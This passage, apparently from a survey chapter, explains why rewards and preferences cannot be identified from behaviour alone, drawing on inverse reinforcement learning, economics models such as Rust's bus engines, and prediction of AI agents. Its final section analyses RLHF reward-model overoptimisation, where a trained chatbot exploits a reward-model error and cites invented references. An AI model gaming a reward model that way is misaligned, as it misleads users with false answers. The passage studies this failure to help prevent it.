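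After the second step, every reward function that favours some policies over others is a point on a sphere of radius 1. A distance of 0 means that two functions rank all policies in the same order. The maximum distance of 1 means that they are at opposite points of the sphere and rank all policies in reverse order, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Two unrelated functions are at right angles and only about 0.71 apart.

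The measure is useful because it tracks how much someone could lose by relying on the wrong reward. Suppose an engineer replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two rewards. Some such replacement always loses at least a smaller fixed multiple of that distance.

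The first step depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so the distance between the same two reward functions can change with the environment. With K = 30, the distance between the driver's two functions is 0 when the chance of a short queue is 50%. At 49% the distance is 1, because she has only one real decision to make and the two functions lead to different choices.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for every environment. If the dynamics change even slightly in a single state, then for any policy the analyst might have observed, the reward functions that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1, or as close to 1 as we like. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as there is at least one state where the chooser's action affects which state comes next. Both results hold for all three behavioural models, and for any other model in which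 potential shaping and redistribution leave behaviour unchanged.

The analyst can therefore recover the driver's whole ranking of policies in one environment and still be wrong about her best policy in another that is almost identical. The self-driving car that learned its reward in the city has this problem in the countryside, and the theorem shows that it could have the same problem in a city with slightly different traffic.

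### Worst cases, and assumptions that exclude them

These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward function fits the data, but not that an analyst is likely to choose it or that a person is likely to have it. To reverse the driver's choice after a change of one percentage point, the second function must value a short queue over a long one by more than 50, which is 100 times the difference in value between the station and the hotel. If the analyst is confident that K is at most 10, he can safely predict that she will keep going to the station until the chance of a short queue falls below 47.5%. But the limit on K is a structural assumption, because her choices at 50% are consistent with any K.

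When the dynamics change a lot, the rewards don't have to be extreme for behavior to differ. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent moving around a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with a chance of one third. The other directions work the same way, and an agent that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite one. One reward function might give 1 for any move that ends further right, −1 for any that ends further left, and 0 for straight up or down. A second might give −1 for a move straight right but 2 for either diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to go right earns 1 on average under both functions, so the agent behaves the same way under each. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent always moves in the direction it tries, so it goes right under the first function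 and left under the second.

Another option is to let the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the next state. The analyst can then no longer move reward between next states. Skalse and Abate note that their theorem about changed dynamics does not apply under this restriction, but warn that the problem can remain.

Suppose the taxi driver spends one more step in the queue before her day ends. A new rival function attaches K to that step instead of to the journey. She gets K extra if the queue is short and K less if it is long, whatever she does there. Every reward now depends only on her current state and action, as the restriction requires. When the two queues are equally likely, the gains and losses cancel, so K still can't be inferred from her choice in the town centre. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 49% chance of a short queue, the station is worth 1 − 0.018K,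 and she switches to the hotel once K exceeds about 28.

Stronger restrictions can help more. If the analyst knows that only a single move in the whole environment earns any reward, potential shaping can't produce a rival, and the theorem about the discount factor no longer applies. Skalse and Abate also consider an analyst who thinks the true reward is probably simple, or zero for most moves, and uses a method that looks for rewards of that kind. He can then be right with high probability, provided that the rewards of that kind that fit her behaviour also agree in the new environment, which he still has to check. The guarantee fails if her real reward is of a different kind.

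### The same problem in economics

Economists studying dynamic discrete choice found this ambiguity in their models. One well-known model comes from John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace a bus engine. The state is the bus's mileage, and the manager decides each period whether to replace the engine. Each option's payoff depends on the mileage and a random shock.

In 1994 Rust showed that choices alone don't identify the payoffs in such models, and in 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out the extent of the ambiguity. If there are two options and 90 levels of mileage, the analyst has 180 payoffs to find. At each level he observes the probability of replacing the engine, and the probability of keeping it is one minus that, so he has only 90 independent facts. This leaves 90 payoffs free, one for each level of mileage.

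Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the relationship as

πₐ = Mₐπⱼ + bₐ, where Mₐ = (I − γFₐ)(I − γFⱼ)⁻¹.

Here πₐ and πⱼ list the payoffs of option a and a reference option j in every state. Fₐ and Fⱼ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under each option, and I is the identity matrix. The analyst can calculate Mₐ from the dynamics and the discount factor, and bₐ from these and the observed choice probabilities. If he assumes payoffs for the reference option, the formula gives the payoffs of all the other options, and any assumed payoffs will fit the data equally well.

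The free number for each state is the potential Φ(s) in another form. Economists usually let payoffs depend on the current state and option but not the next state, so the change they can't detect is potential shaping with γΦ(s′) averaged over the possible next states. The taxi driver in the queue is also an example of this.

Researchers often remove the ambiguity by setting some payoffs to zero. Abbring and Daljord note in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2019) that the data can't refute this assumption but that it may change the model's predictions about new conditions. For example, suppose a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 pays a cost in the year it enters a market, earns a profit in each later year it stays, and receives a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. The table leaves out the random shocks.

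| | Entry cost | Yearly profit | Scrap value | Enter and leave next year | Enter and stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of payoffs | 20 | 3 | 10 | −11 | 7 |
| Second set of payoffs | 11 | 2 | 0 | −11 | 7 |

An analyst who assumed that the equipment had no scrap value would find the second set. It comes from the first by giving an active firm a potential of 10, so both sets predict the same behaviour. If the government gave every new firm a grant of 5, entering and leaving the next year would be worth −6 under both. If it instead paid 60% of the entry cost, the same plan would be worth 1 under the first set and −4.4 under the second, so only the first set predicts that firms would enter just to collect the subsidy and sell their equipment.

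Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same kind of error in a fuller simulation. An analyst who wrongly sets the firms' fixed costs to zero overestimates their entry costs and scrap values, and then overestimates how many firms will enter and leave in response to a percentage subsidy. An analyst who wrongly sets the scrap value to zero may predict a change in the wrong direction.

### Which predictions survive

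Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when all the payoffs that fit the data predict the same behaviour under new conditions.

| Change | Do the data identify the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to a payoff, such as a fixed tuition subsidy | Yes |
| Removing an option, with the dynamics of the others unchanged | Yes |
| Changing one option's payoffs by a percentage | No |
| Giving one group of people another group's payoffs | Only in special cases |
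| Adding an option | Only if its payoffs and dynamics are suitable combinations of those of existing options |
| Changing the dynamics or the discount factor | Only in special cases |

Potential shaping explains most of this pattern. Suppose two sets of payoffs differ only by shaping. If we add the same known amounts to both, they still differ only by shaping and so predict the same behaviour. The same is true if we remove an option from both. But if we multiply the payoffs of just one option by 0.4, this also scales that option's shaping terms, and the shaping terms no longer cancel across options. When the dynamics change, the shaping terms still contain averages over the old probabilities, so they generally don't cancel either. In the notation above, behaviour under new dynamics is identified only if Mₐ stays the same for every option.

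Past choices can leave a policy's effect on welfare undetermined even when they identify its effect on behaviour. Suppose a policy doubles all of the firm's payoffs. Both sets of payoffs in the table predict the same new behaviour, but a firm already in the market and planning to stay would gain 30 under the first set and 20 under the second. For fixed additions such as the grant of 5, the data identify both the behaviour and the gain.

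Economists can predict more by assuming a particular formula for payoffs. They often split a payoff into a fixed cost and a return that depends on outside conditions, such as market prices. If prices vary enough, the data determine how payoffs respond to them, but not the fixed costs. Economists can then predict what would happen if prices became more volatile, which is a change in dynamics. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the data determine most published predictions of this kind, if the formula is right.

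Kalouptsidi and colleagues also test this approach on American farmland, using a model that Paul Scott developed in 2013. In the model, landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. Scott had to assume values for some of the switching costs, and he set them to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used the resale prices of land as extra evidence about its long-run value and rejected that assumption. They then compared Scott's version with one that used the price data. Both versions gave the same estimate of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted different responses to an increase in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and some of those responses were in opposite directions.

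So far the analyst has known the discount factor, but choices alone don't identify that either. For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of payoffs fits the data. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, report that most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99. They show that weaker assumptions, such as payoffs rising with market profitability, can narrow the range. Applying that assumption to the planting choices of farmers in Story County, Iowa, they found a discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. These farmers would value a dollar next year at 68 to 85 cents today, so they are less patient than most studies assume.

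When the data and assumptions don't determine a single prediction, economists can report a range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate bounds on outcomes such as average welfare and show how these bounds narrow as the analyst adds mild assumptions about payoffs. This applies the approach used in the support sets for apples and beans to decisions over time.

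The bounds also depend on the assumed distribution of the random shocks. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Norets and Shimizu, 2023) reports simulations in which the standard logit model gave misleading results when the shocks had a different distribution from the one it assumes, especially for predictions about new conditions.

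## When the chooser's beliefs and mistakes are also unknown

In the previous section, the analyst knew how the taxi driver turned her wants into actions, and he assumed that she knew how often the station queue was short. Now suppose he doesn't know how she makes her choices or what she believes about the queue. He sees her wait outside the hotel every day, although drivers who go to the station earn more. She may like the hotel, she may want the money but overestimate the chance of a long queue, or she may be following a habit that no longer has much to do with what she wants.

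If the taxi company gives its drivers an app that shows the queue, a driver who likes the hotel will stay there, and one who was wrong about the queue will leave whenever the queue is short. A driver acting out of habit might do either. Her behaviour before the app fits all three explanations, so the analyst can't predict from that behaviour alone how she will respond to the app.

Two people can even make the same choice for opposite reasons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. If she calls, the better hand wins the money, and if she folds, Bob takes it. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her hand, but he has been betting very confidently, and she decides to call.

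She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large sum, and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two explanations give different predictions if she sees his cards before she decides:

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's cards are hidden | Call | Call |
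| Bob shows a weaker hand | Call | Fold |
| Bob shows the winning pair | Fold | Call |

Economists usually deal with unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. If hands like Alice's usually win, the analyst would conclude that she wants the money. If Alice wants Bob to win, the analyst will be wrong whichever cards Bob shows.

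### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann focus on unknown mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all her skills, biases and errors. The analyst sees only the resulting policy π = p(R) and must infer both R and p from it. To make his task as easy as possible, they assume he already knows what she does in every state.

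The woman in the canteen shows why this isn't enough. Here are three explanations of her choices:

| What she wants | Curry | Soup | Salad | Sandwich | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry most of all | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Takes the dish with the highest number |
| Curry least of all | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | Takes the dish with the lowest number |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes down a fixed list: curry, soup, salad, sandwich |

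All three explanations predict the same choice from every menu of these four dishes. But a friend choosing the lunch she would like best should bring curry if she is rational and a sandwich if she is anti-rational. If she wants nothing, it doesn't matter what the friend brings. The explanations also predict different choices if someone teaches her to choose better, since the rational woman would carry on as before and the anti-rational one would switch to sandwiches.

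For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

More observations don't necessarily help. If the analyst knew that the taxi driver always chose optimally, watching her under all possible dynamics would in principle let him remove the ambiguities of the previous section, apart from harmless rescaling. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even this may not be enough when the planner is also unknown, because each explanation can account for her behaviour in every environment.

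This matters most to someone designing a machine to act on the chooser's behalf. Suppose each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to her, and the machine has to bring either curry or salad. Whichever it brings, she could be 2 worse off than with the other dish, because the one it brings could be worth −1 and the other 1. If the machine tosses a coin, she loses at most 1 on average, which is half of the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that no policy can guarantee an average loss below half of the largest possible one.

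### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

The anti-rational woman seems far-fetched, so the analyst might look for the simplest explanation that fits the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They prove two steps of their argument and leave one as a conjecture.

The first step shows that some useless explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour can generate her policy, since a program only has to apply one to the other. So no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But an analyst who has a program for the policy needs only a few more symbols to write "she wants nothing and follows this policy". He can just as easily write "she gets a reward of 1 for following this policy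 and 0 otherwise, and always takes the largest immediate reward". If c is the length of these small additions, then

K(useless explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

In the second step, the analyst takes a program for her real planner and reward and puts a minus sign in front of each. The new planner treats every reward as if it were its negative, so the two signs cancel and the policy stays the same. The anti-rational explanation, that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want, is therefore only a few symbols longer than the original. If he treats an explanation as half as likely for each extra binary digit in its program, and the minus signs add three digits, he should still think the anti-rational explanation one eighth as likely as the original.

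Both steps assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for her real wants and biases, but he would have to know them already.

The conjecture is that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the useless ones, because it would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and some participants in Slovic and Tversky's study of the Allais choices changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer.

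These are good reasons to think that the reasonable explanation is complex, but they don't show that it is more complex than the shortest program for her behaviour. That program might work out what she wants and how she would try to get it. The useless explanations would then have to contain it, so they would be a few symbols longer than the reasonable one, and a preference for simplicity would favour the reasonable one only by that small margin. So even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives the analyst little protection against the useless explanations or the opposite reward.

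Other ways of measuring simplicity don't help much either. If the analyst asks only for a simple reward function, the simplest is one that says the chooser wants nothing. If he asks only for a simple planner, he can move all the complexity into a reward for following the policy. Penalising programs that take a long time to run doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants nothing, because that program takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

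### Assuming that people are fairly competent

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, such as that others usually act sensibly. If the analyst assumes that the woman in the canteen is fairly good at getting what she wants, he can reject the anti-rational explanation.

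Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, because she could be anti-rational everywhere. They therefore also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the analyst knows what she wanted in some of the tasks.

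They tested these assumptions on simulated agents moving around small grids, where seven squares had rewards or penalties. One kind of agent planned perfectly. Five others had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and there was a version of each of the six that also made random mistakes. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the researchers used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much real reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum:

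| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume random mistakes only | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The method in the last row was the best at predicting what the perfect agents would do. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of these agents' moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. Yet its inferred rewards were almost worthless, so an analyst who checked only its predictions would have picked the wrong method. The 2.6% was the same for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the network had explained their behaviour entirely through the planner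 and learned nothing about what they wanted.

Learning the planner also reduced the reward recovered from perfect agents. The researchers recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward with an exact calculation of perfect planning, but less than 90% with every planner learned by a neural network. When the same agents also made random mistakes, however, the researchers recovered only 8.7% with the exact calculation.

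Each assumption can fail for real people. Shah and colleagues say that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what an analyst learns about a woman's mistakes at work may not apply to how she invests her savings. The assumption that a person's choices are close to optimal fails when her mistakes are large and consistent. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline. An analyst who assumes that she plans well might infer that she enjoys working late on it. He would then predict that she will start her next paper just as late, even if her supervisor tells her that papers usually take six weeks. If she had underestimated the work, she would start earlier after hearing this.

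The remaining option is to find tasks where the analyst knows what people want. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can infer rewards directly from new behaviour. They prove that with enough data the network's inferences become as accurate as the behaviour allows, even if people plan badly or only gesture at what they want. But the guarantee requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't cover people who start making different mistakes in a new situation.

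Nobody has a perfect model of human mistakes, so it matters how much harm a small error in the model does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small biases chosen to do as much damage as possible can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under further assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. An analyst who relies on an approximate model therefore needs a reason to think that its errors won't greatly distort the inferred reward in the case at hand.

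However, mistakes can be useful if the analyst models them correctly. The taxi driver's random mistakes revealed how much worse each option was. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) find in *Human irrationality* that systematic irrationality, when correctly modelled, can also reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality would.

Even if the analyst knows what kind of mistakes the taxi driver makes, he may not know how often she makes them. Suppose she goes to the station 62% of the time. Under the logit formula, the station could be worth 50p more to her than the hotel if β is 1, or 25p more if β is 2, because the formula uses only the product of β and the difference in value. Now the hotel starts paying drivers 50p to wait. If β is 1, the two options become equally good and she goes to the station half the time. If β is 2, the hotel becomes 25p better and she goes to the station only 38%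 of the time. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) studies the same ambiguity in competitive games and resolves it by fixing the overall scale of the rewards. If the analyst did this here by setting β to 1, he would predict 50% whatever the true value of β was.

### When the analyst knows what an AI wants but not what it believes

Unknown beliefs can leave a choice undetermined even if the analyst knows the utility function exactly and the chooser always maximises it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt study this problem for an AI system in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They represent the AI's beliefs as a causal model, which is a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The analyst can't see this model, only what the AI does in training and what happens as a result.

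They assume that the AI is grounded in its training environment, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities of all the results of every decision it could take there. This assumption is similar to rational expectations, but it doesn't require the model to be correct anywhere else.

The analyst wants to know what the AI will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues define two levels of success:

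- The AI is **weakly predictable** if the analyst can rule out at least one decision, because another is better under every model that the AI might have.
- The AI is **strongly predictable** if he can rule out every decision except one.

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient gets better and 0 if not. There are five equally common types of patient, and the AI's goal is for as many patients as possible to get better. After the AI is trained, doctors start using it for patients who also take a drug that fixes Z at 1.

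Here are two models that the AI might have. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Z in training | Outcomes in training (both models) | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
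| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

The models agree about everything that happens in training, so no amount of training data can show which one the AI has. They also agree about patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change, but they disagree about the other three types. When patients of those three types are on the drug, the AI gives them treatment 1 if it has model A and treatment 0 if it has model B.

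Bellot and colleagues define the AI's preference gap as the difference between the average outcomes it expects from two treatments. The analyst can find every possible gap by dividing the patients into two groups. He knows the outcomes for the 40% who had Z = 1 in training. These patients add 0.4 to the average for treatment 1 and 0.2 to the average for treatment 0. The AI's model could predict any outcomes for the other 60%, so they could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to either average.

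| | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the gap under model B. The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, compared with −0.6 under model A. It is that low only if the AI expects treatment 1 to work for all of the unknown 60% and treatment 0 to work for none of them. Either treatment could be much worse than the other, so the analyst can't rule out either. The training data narrow the range of possible gaps, which could otherwise be as low as −1 in either direction.

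### When the analyst can rule out a decision

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose a share q of patients had Z = 1 in training, whichever treatment they received. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average outcomes for these patients under treatments 1 and 0. The analyst can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

q·m₁ > q·m₀ + (1 − q).

The left side is the worst the AI could expect from treatment 1, and the right side is the best it could expect from treatment 0. In the example, m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0.5. With q at 0.4, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the condition fails. If 80% of patients had Z = 1 in training, with the same average outcomes, the two sides would be 0.8 and 0.6. The AI would then certainly choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug.

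The condition is easier to meet when the new circumstance was common in training, because the AI's model can then be wrong about fewer patients. In this example q has to be above two thirds. Even if treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 never did, q would have to be above one half.

Predicting what the AI will do for a particular group of patients can be harder. Suppose the AI also sees each patient's pulse, and half of the patients with Z = 1 have a fast pulse. If q is 0.8 and the average outcomes are the same, the guaranteed gap for patients with a fast pulse falls from 0.2 to 0, so the analyst can no longer rule out treatment 0. The drug might affect the pulse too, so the 20% of patients whose blood pressure it changes could all end up in this group.

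Bellot and colleagues also consider what happens if the assumptions hold only approximately. The table shows the lower limit on each gap in the medical example.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over treatment 0 | Treatment 0 over treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model is exactly right about training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities for training can be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
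| It pursues its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the real outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something has changed patients' blood pressure, and the AI knows only that 90% now have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something has changed patients' blood pressure, and the AI knows nothing else about the change | −1 | −1 |

Small errors in the AI's model, or a goal slightly different from the one it was trained on, widen the range, but the data are still useful. If the AI only roughly maximises its utility, the analyst can still rule out a treatment, but only if the guaranteed gap is larger than the smallest difference the AI reliably acts on. But when the AI knows only that something has changed, its past behaviour can't be used to predict its choice. The limits for the older patients in the fourth row, where 90% have Z = 1, may also be looser than necessary, because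 Bellot and colleagues don't prove that they are the tightest possible.

The analyst can narrow the range by training the AI in more environments. For example, if the new situation changes both blood pressure and diet, data from patients whose doctors had already changed their diets would help.

He can also add an assumption about causes. Suppose he and the AI both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. Patients whose blood pressure the drug sets to 1 should then do as well on average as those who already had Z = 1. Treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Models A and B both break this assumption, because a patient's type affects both her blood pressure and her outcome. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker version, which has to hold only among patients who are alike in some other observed respect,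 still narrows the range.

All these limits require data on how each treatment works, including treatments the AI would normally avoid, so the AI must have tried those at some point in training. The limits also assume unlimited data and no feedback between variables. An analyst could ask a language model which treatment it would choose for patients on the drug, but Bellot and colleagues caution that its answer may not match what it actually chooses.

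## Learned reward models optimised beyond their training data

Developers of language models fit utility functions to people's choices. People compare two answers to the same question and say which is better, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers to match their comparisons. The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training changes the language model's answers, so the reward model ends up scoring answers unlike the ones people compared.

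Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out the standard procedure. The logit formula turns the reward model's scores for two answers, r(y) and r(y′), into the probability that a person prefers y. Developers adjust r to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. They then train the language model, which is the policy, to maximise

average r(y) − λ × KL(policy, reference policy).

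The reference policy is usually the language model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons it ranks correctly. The sample-size guarantees for fitted preferences apply to this test, but not to how well the reward model ranks the answers that the policy gives after training.

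### A small average error and the largest possible loss

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a question. One is correct, one is vague, and one cites references that don't exist. The reward model scores the first two correctly but scores the third 10 points too high.

| Answer | Share of the data | True value | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.95% | 5 | 5 |
| Vague | 49.95% | 3 | 3 |
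| Invented references | 0.1% | 0 | 10 |

The average error is only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the developers test the reward model on random pairs of these answers, about one pair in 500 will include the invented references, so its accuracy will be at least 99.8%. A test set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing no invented references, so the developers may not notice the problem. Yet a policy that maximises the score always gives the answer with invented references. The user gets 0 instead of 5, the largest possible loss.

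The loss is smaller if the developers optimise less. In best-of-n sampling, they leave the language model unchanged, draw n answers from it, and show the user the highest-scoring one. If the model gives answers in the same proportions as the data, a single draw is worth 4.00 to the user on average. With 16 draws, answers with invented references turn up 1.6% of the time, and the average rises to 4.92. With 1,000 draws, they turn up 63% of the time, and the average falls to 1.84, because the reward model mistakenly scores them above correct answers.

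### How low the error has to be

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out when a low test error guarantees a good policy. They measure the error as the average difference between the fitted and true rewards, divided by the range of the true rewards. In the chatbot example this is 0.01/5 = 0.002. They measure the policy's failure by its regret, which is the true value it loses compared with the best policy, divided by the gap in true value between the best and worst policies. The policy of always inventing references has a regret of 1.

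They call a data distribution safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to an optimised policy with a regret below L. Their positive result is that if the data give every action in every state some probability, the distribution is safe once ε is small enough. With no penalty, it is enough that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L,

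where R is the true reward, J is a policy's discounted total reward, and min D is the probability of the rarest state and action in the data.

For a single question, the terms with γ and the two ranges cancel, leaving min D × L/√2. To rule out a regret of 1 in the chatbot example, the bound requires an average error below 0.001/√2, or about 0.0035 on the original scale. The actual cutoff is 0.005, at which the answer with invented references could score 5 and tie with the correct one. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is tight up to a factor of √2, and in this example it is too strict by exactly that factor.

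The bound is hard to meet because it depends on the rarest answer. If there are a million possible answers, the rarest has a share of at most one in a million, so the average error has to be below about one in a million. A language model has far more possible answers, so its average error would have to be even smaller.

If developers instead fix the error ε they can achieve, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. Any policy with a regret of at least L is optimal under some reward model with an average error below ε if the states and actions the policy visits have a total probability below ε in the data. This model can give the highest possible reward to everything the bad policy does and the correct reward everywhere else. In the chatbot example, invented references have a probability of 0.001, which is below the error of 0.002.

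No data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no states and actions in common. With an error ε of 1%, 100 such policies are enough, because at least one of them must get 1% or less of the data. In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, and the training data will contain hardly any examples of some of them.

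Fluri and colleagues also show that training without a penalty is safe exactly when the data distribution satisfies a list of linear inequalities. But the inequalities depend on the true reward, so developers can't check them in practice.

These are worst-case results, like those about changed dynamics. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri and colleagues do not determine how often training would produce such a model.

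### What the penalty can and cannot do

The penalty for leaving the reference policy is the usual protection against such errors. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a simple form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use to study how much training can achieve:

policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

If the chatbot's reference policy gives the three answers in the same proportions as the data, the formula produces these results:

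| λ | How often it invents references | Average fitted score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 4.01 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.22 | 4.18 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.56 | 4.38 |
| 1 | 20.7% | 5.85 | 3.77 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 9.89 | 0.11 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the fitted score keeps rising, but the true value rises and then falls. The penalty works well with λ at 2, but with λ at 1 the user would have been better off without the training.

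Fluri and colleagues prove that if the data cover every state and action and the error is small enough, the penalised policy has lower regret than the reference policy. The only exception is when the reference policy is already the best one under the true reward and the penalty. Their result doesn't establish how large the improvement will be, and the error may again have to be impossibly small.

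For any fixed error and any λ, some distributions remain unsafe even with a penalty. Suppose invented references make up only 0.01% of the data but the reward model scores them 100 too high, giving an average error of 0.01. With λ at 2, the trained chatbot invents references almost every time. A λ of about 30 prevents this, but it also prevents nearly all of the improvement. No λ raises the average true value above 4.02, compared with 4.00 before training.

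Making the answer ten times rarer divides its starting probability by ten, but the larger error has a much greater effect because it is in the exponent. More generally, Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the loss from reward errors grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. Capping the scores would help in this example, because a single answer that starts out rare enough stays rare if its score is capped.

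Collecting comparisons from the reference policy doesn't remove the problem either. Fluri and colleagues prove that this data is unsafe for training with the KL penalty if every question has at least one bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

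However, all these results describe the policy that best satisfies the objective, and developers may stop training long before the policy gets there. Policy gradient methods, the usual way to train, raise an answer's probability in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. In the first chatbot example, the initial push towards the correct answer is about 80 times as strong as the push towards invented references. If each answer's probability can change separately, the chatbot will learn to give the correct answer and keep giving it for a long time before it switches to invented references.

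Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version for simplified policies and exact calculations. If the fitted and true rewards differ only on answers that are improbable at the start, training on either produces nearly the same policy for a limited time. For the policies to stay close through longer training, those answers must be even less probable at the start. In a real language model, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, so a rare mistake may spread faster than in the chatbot example.

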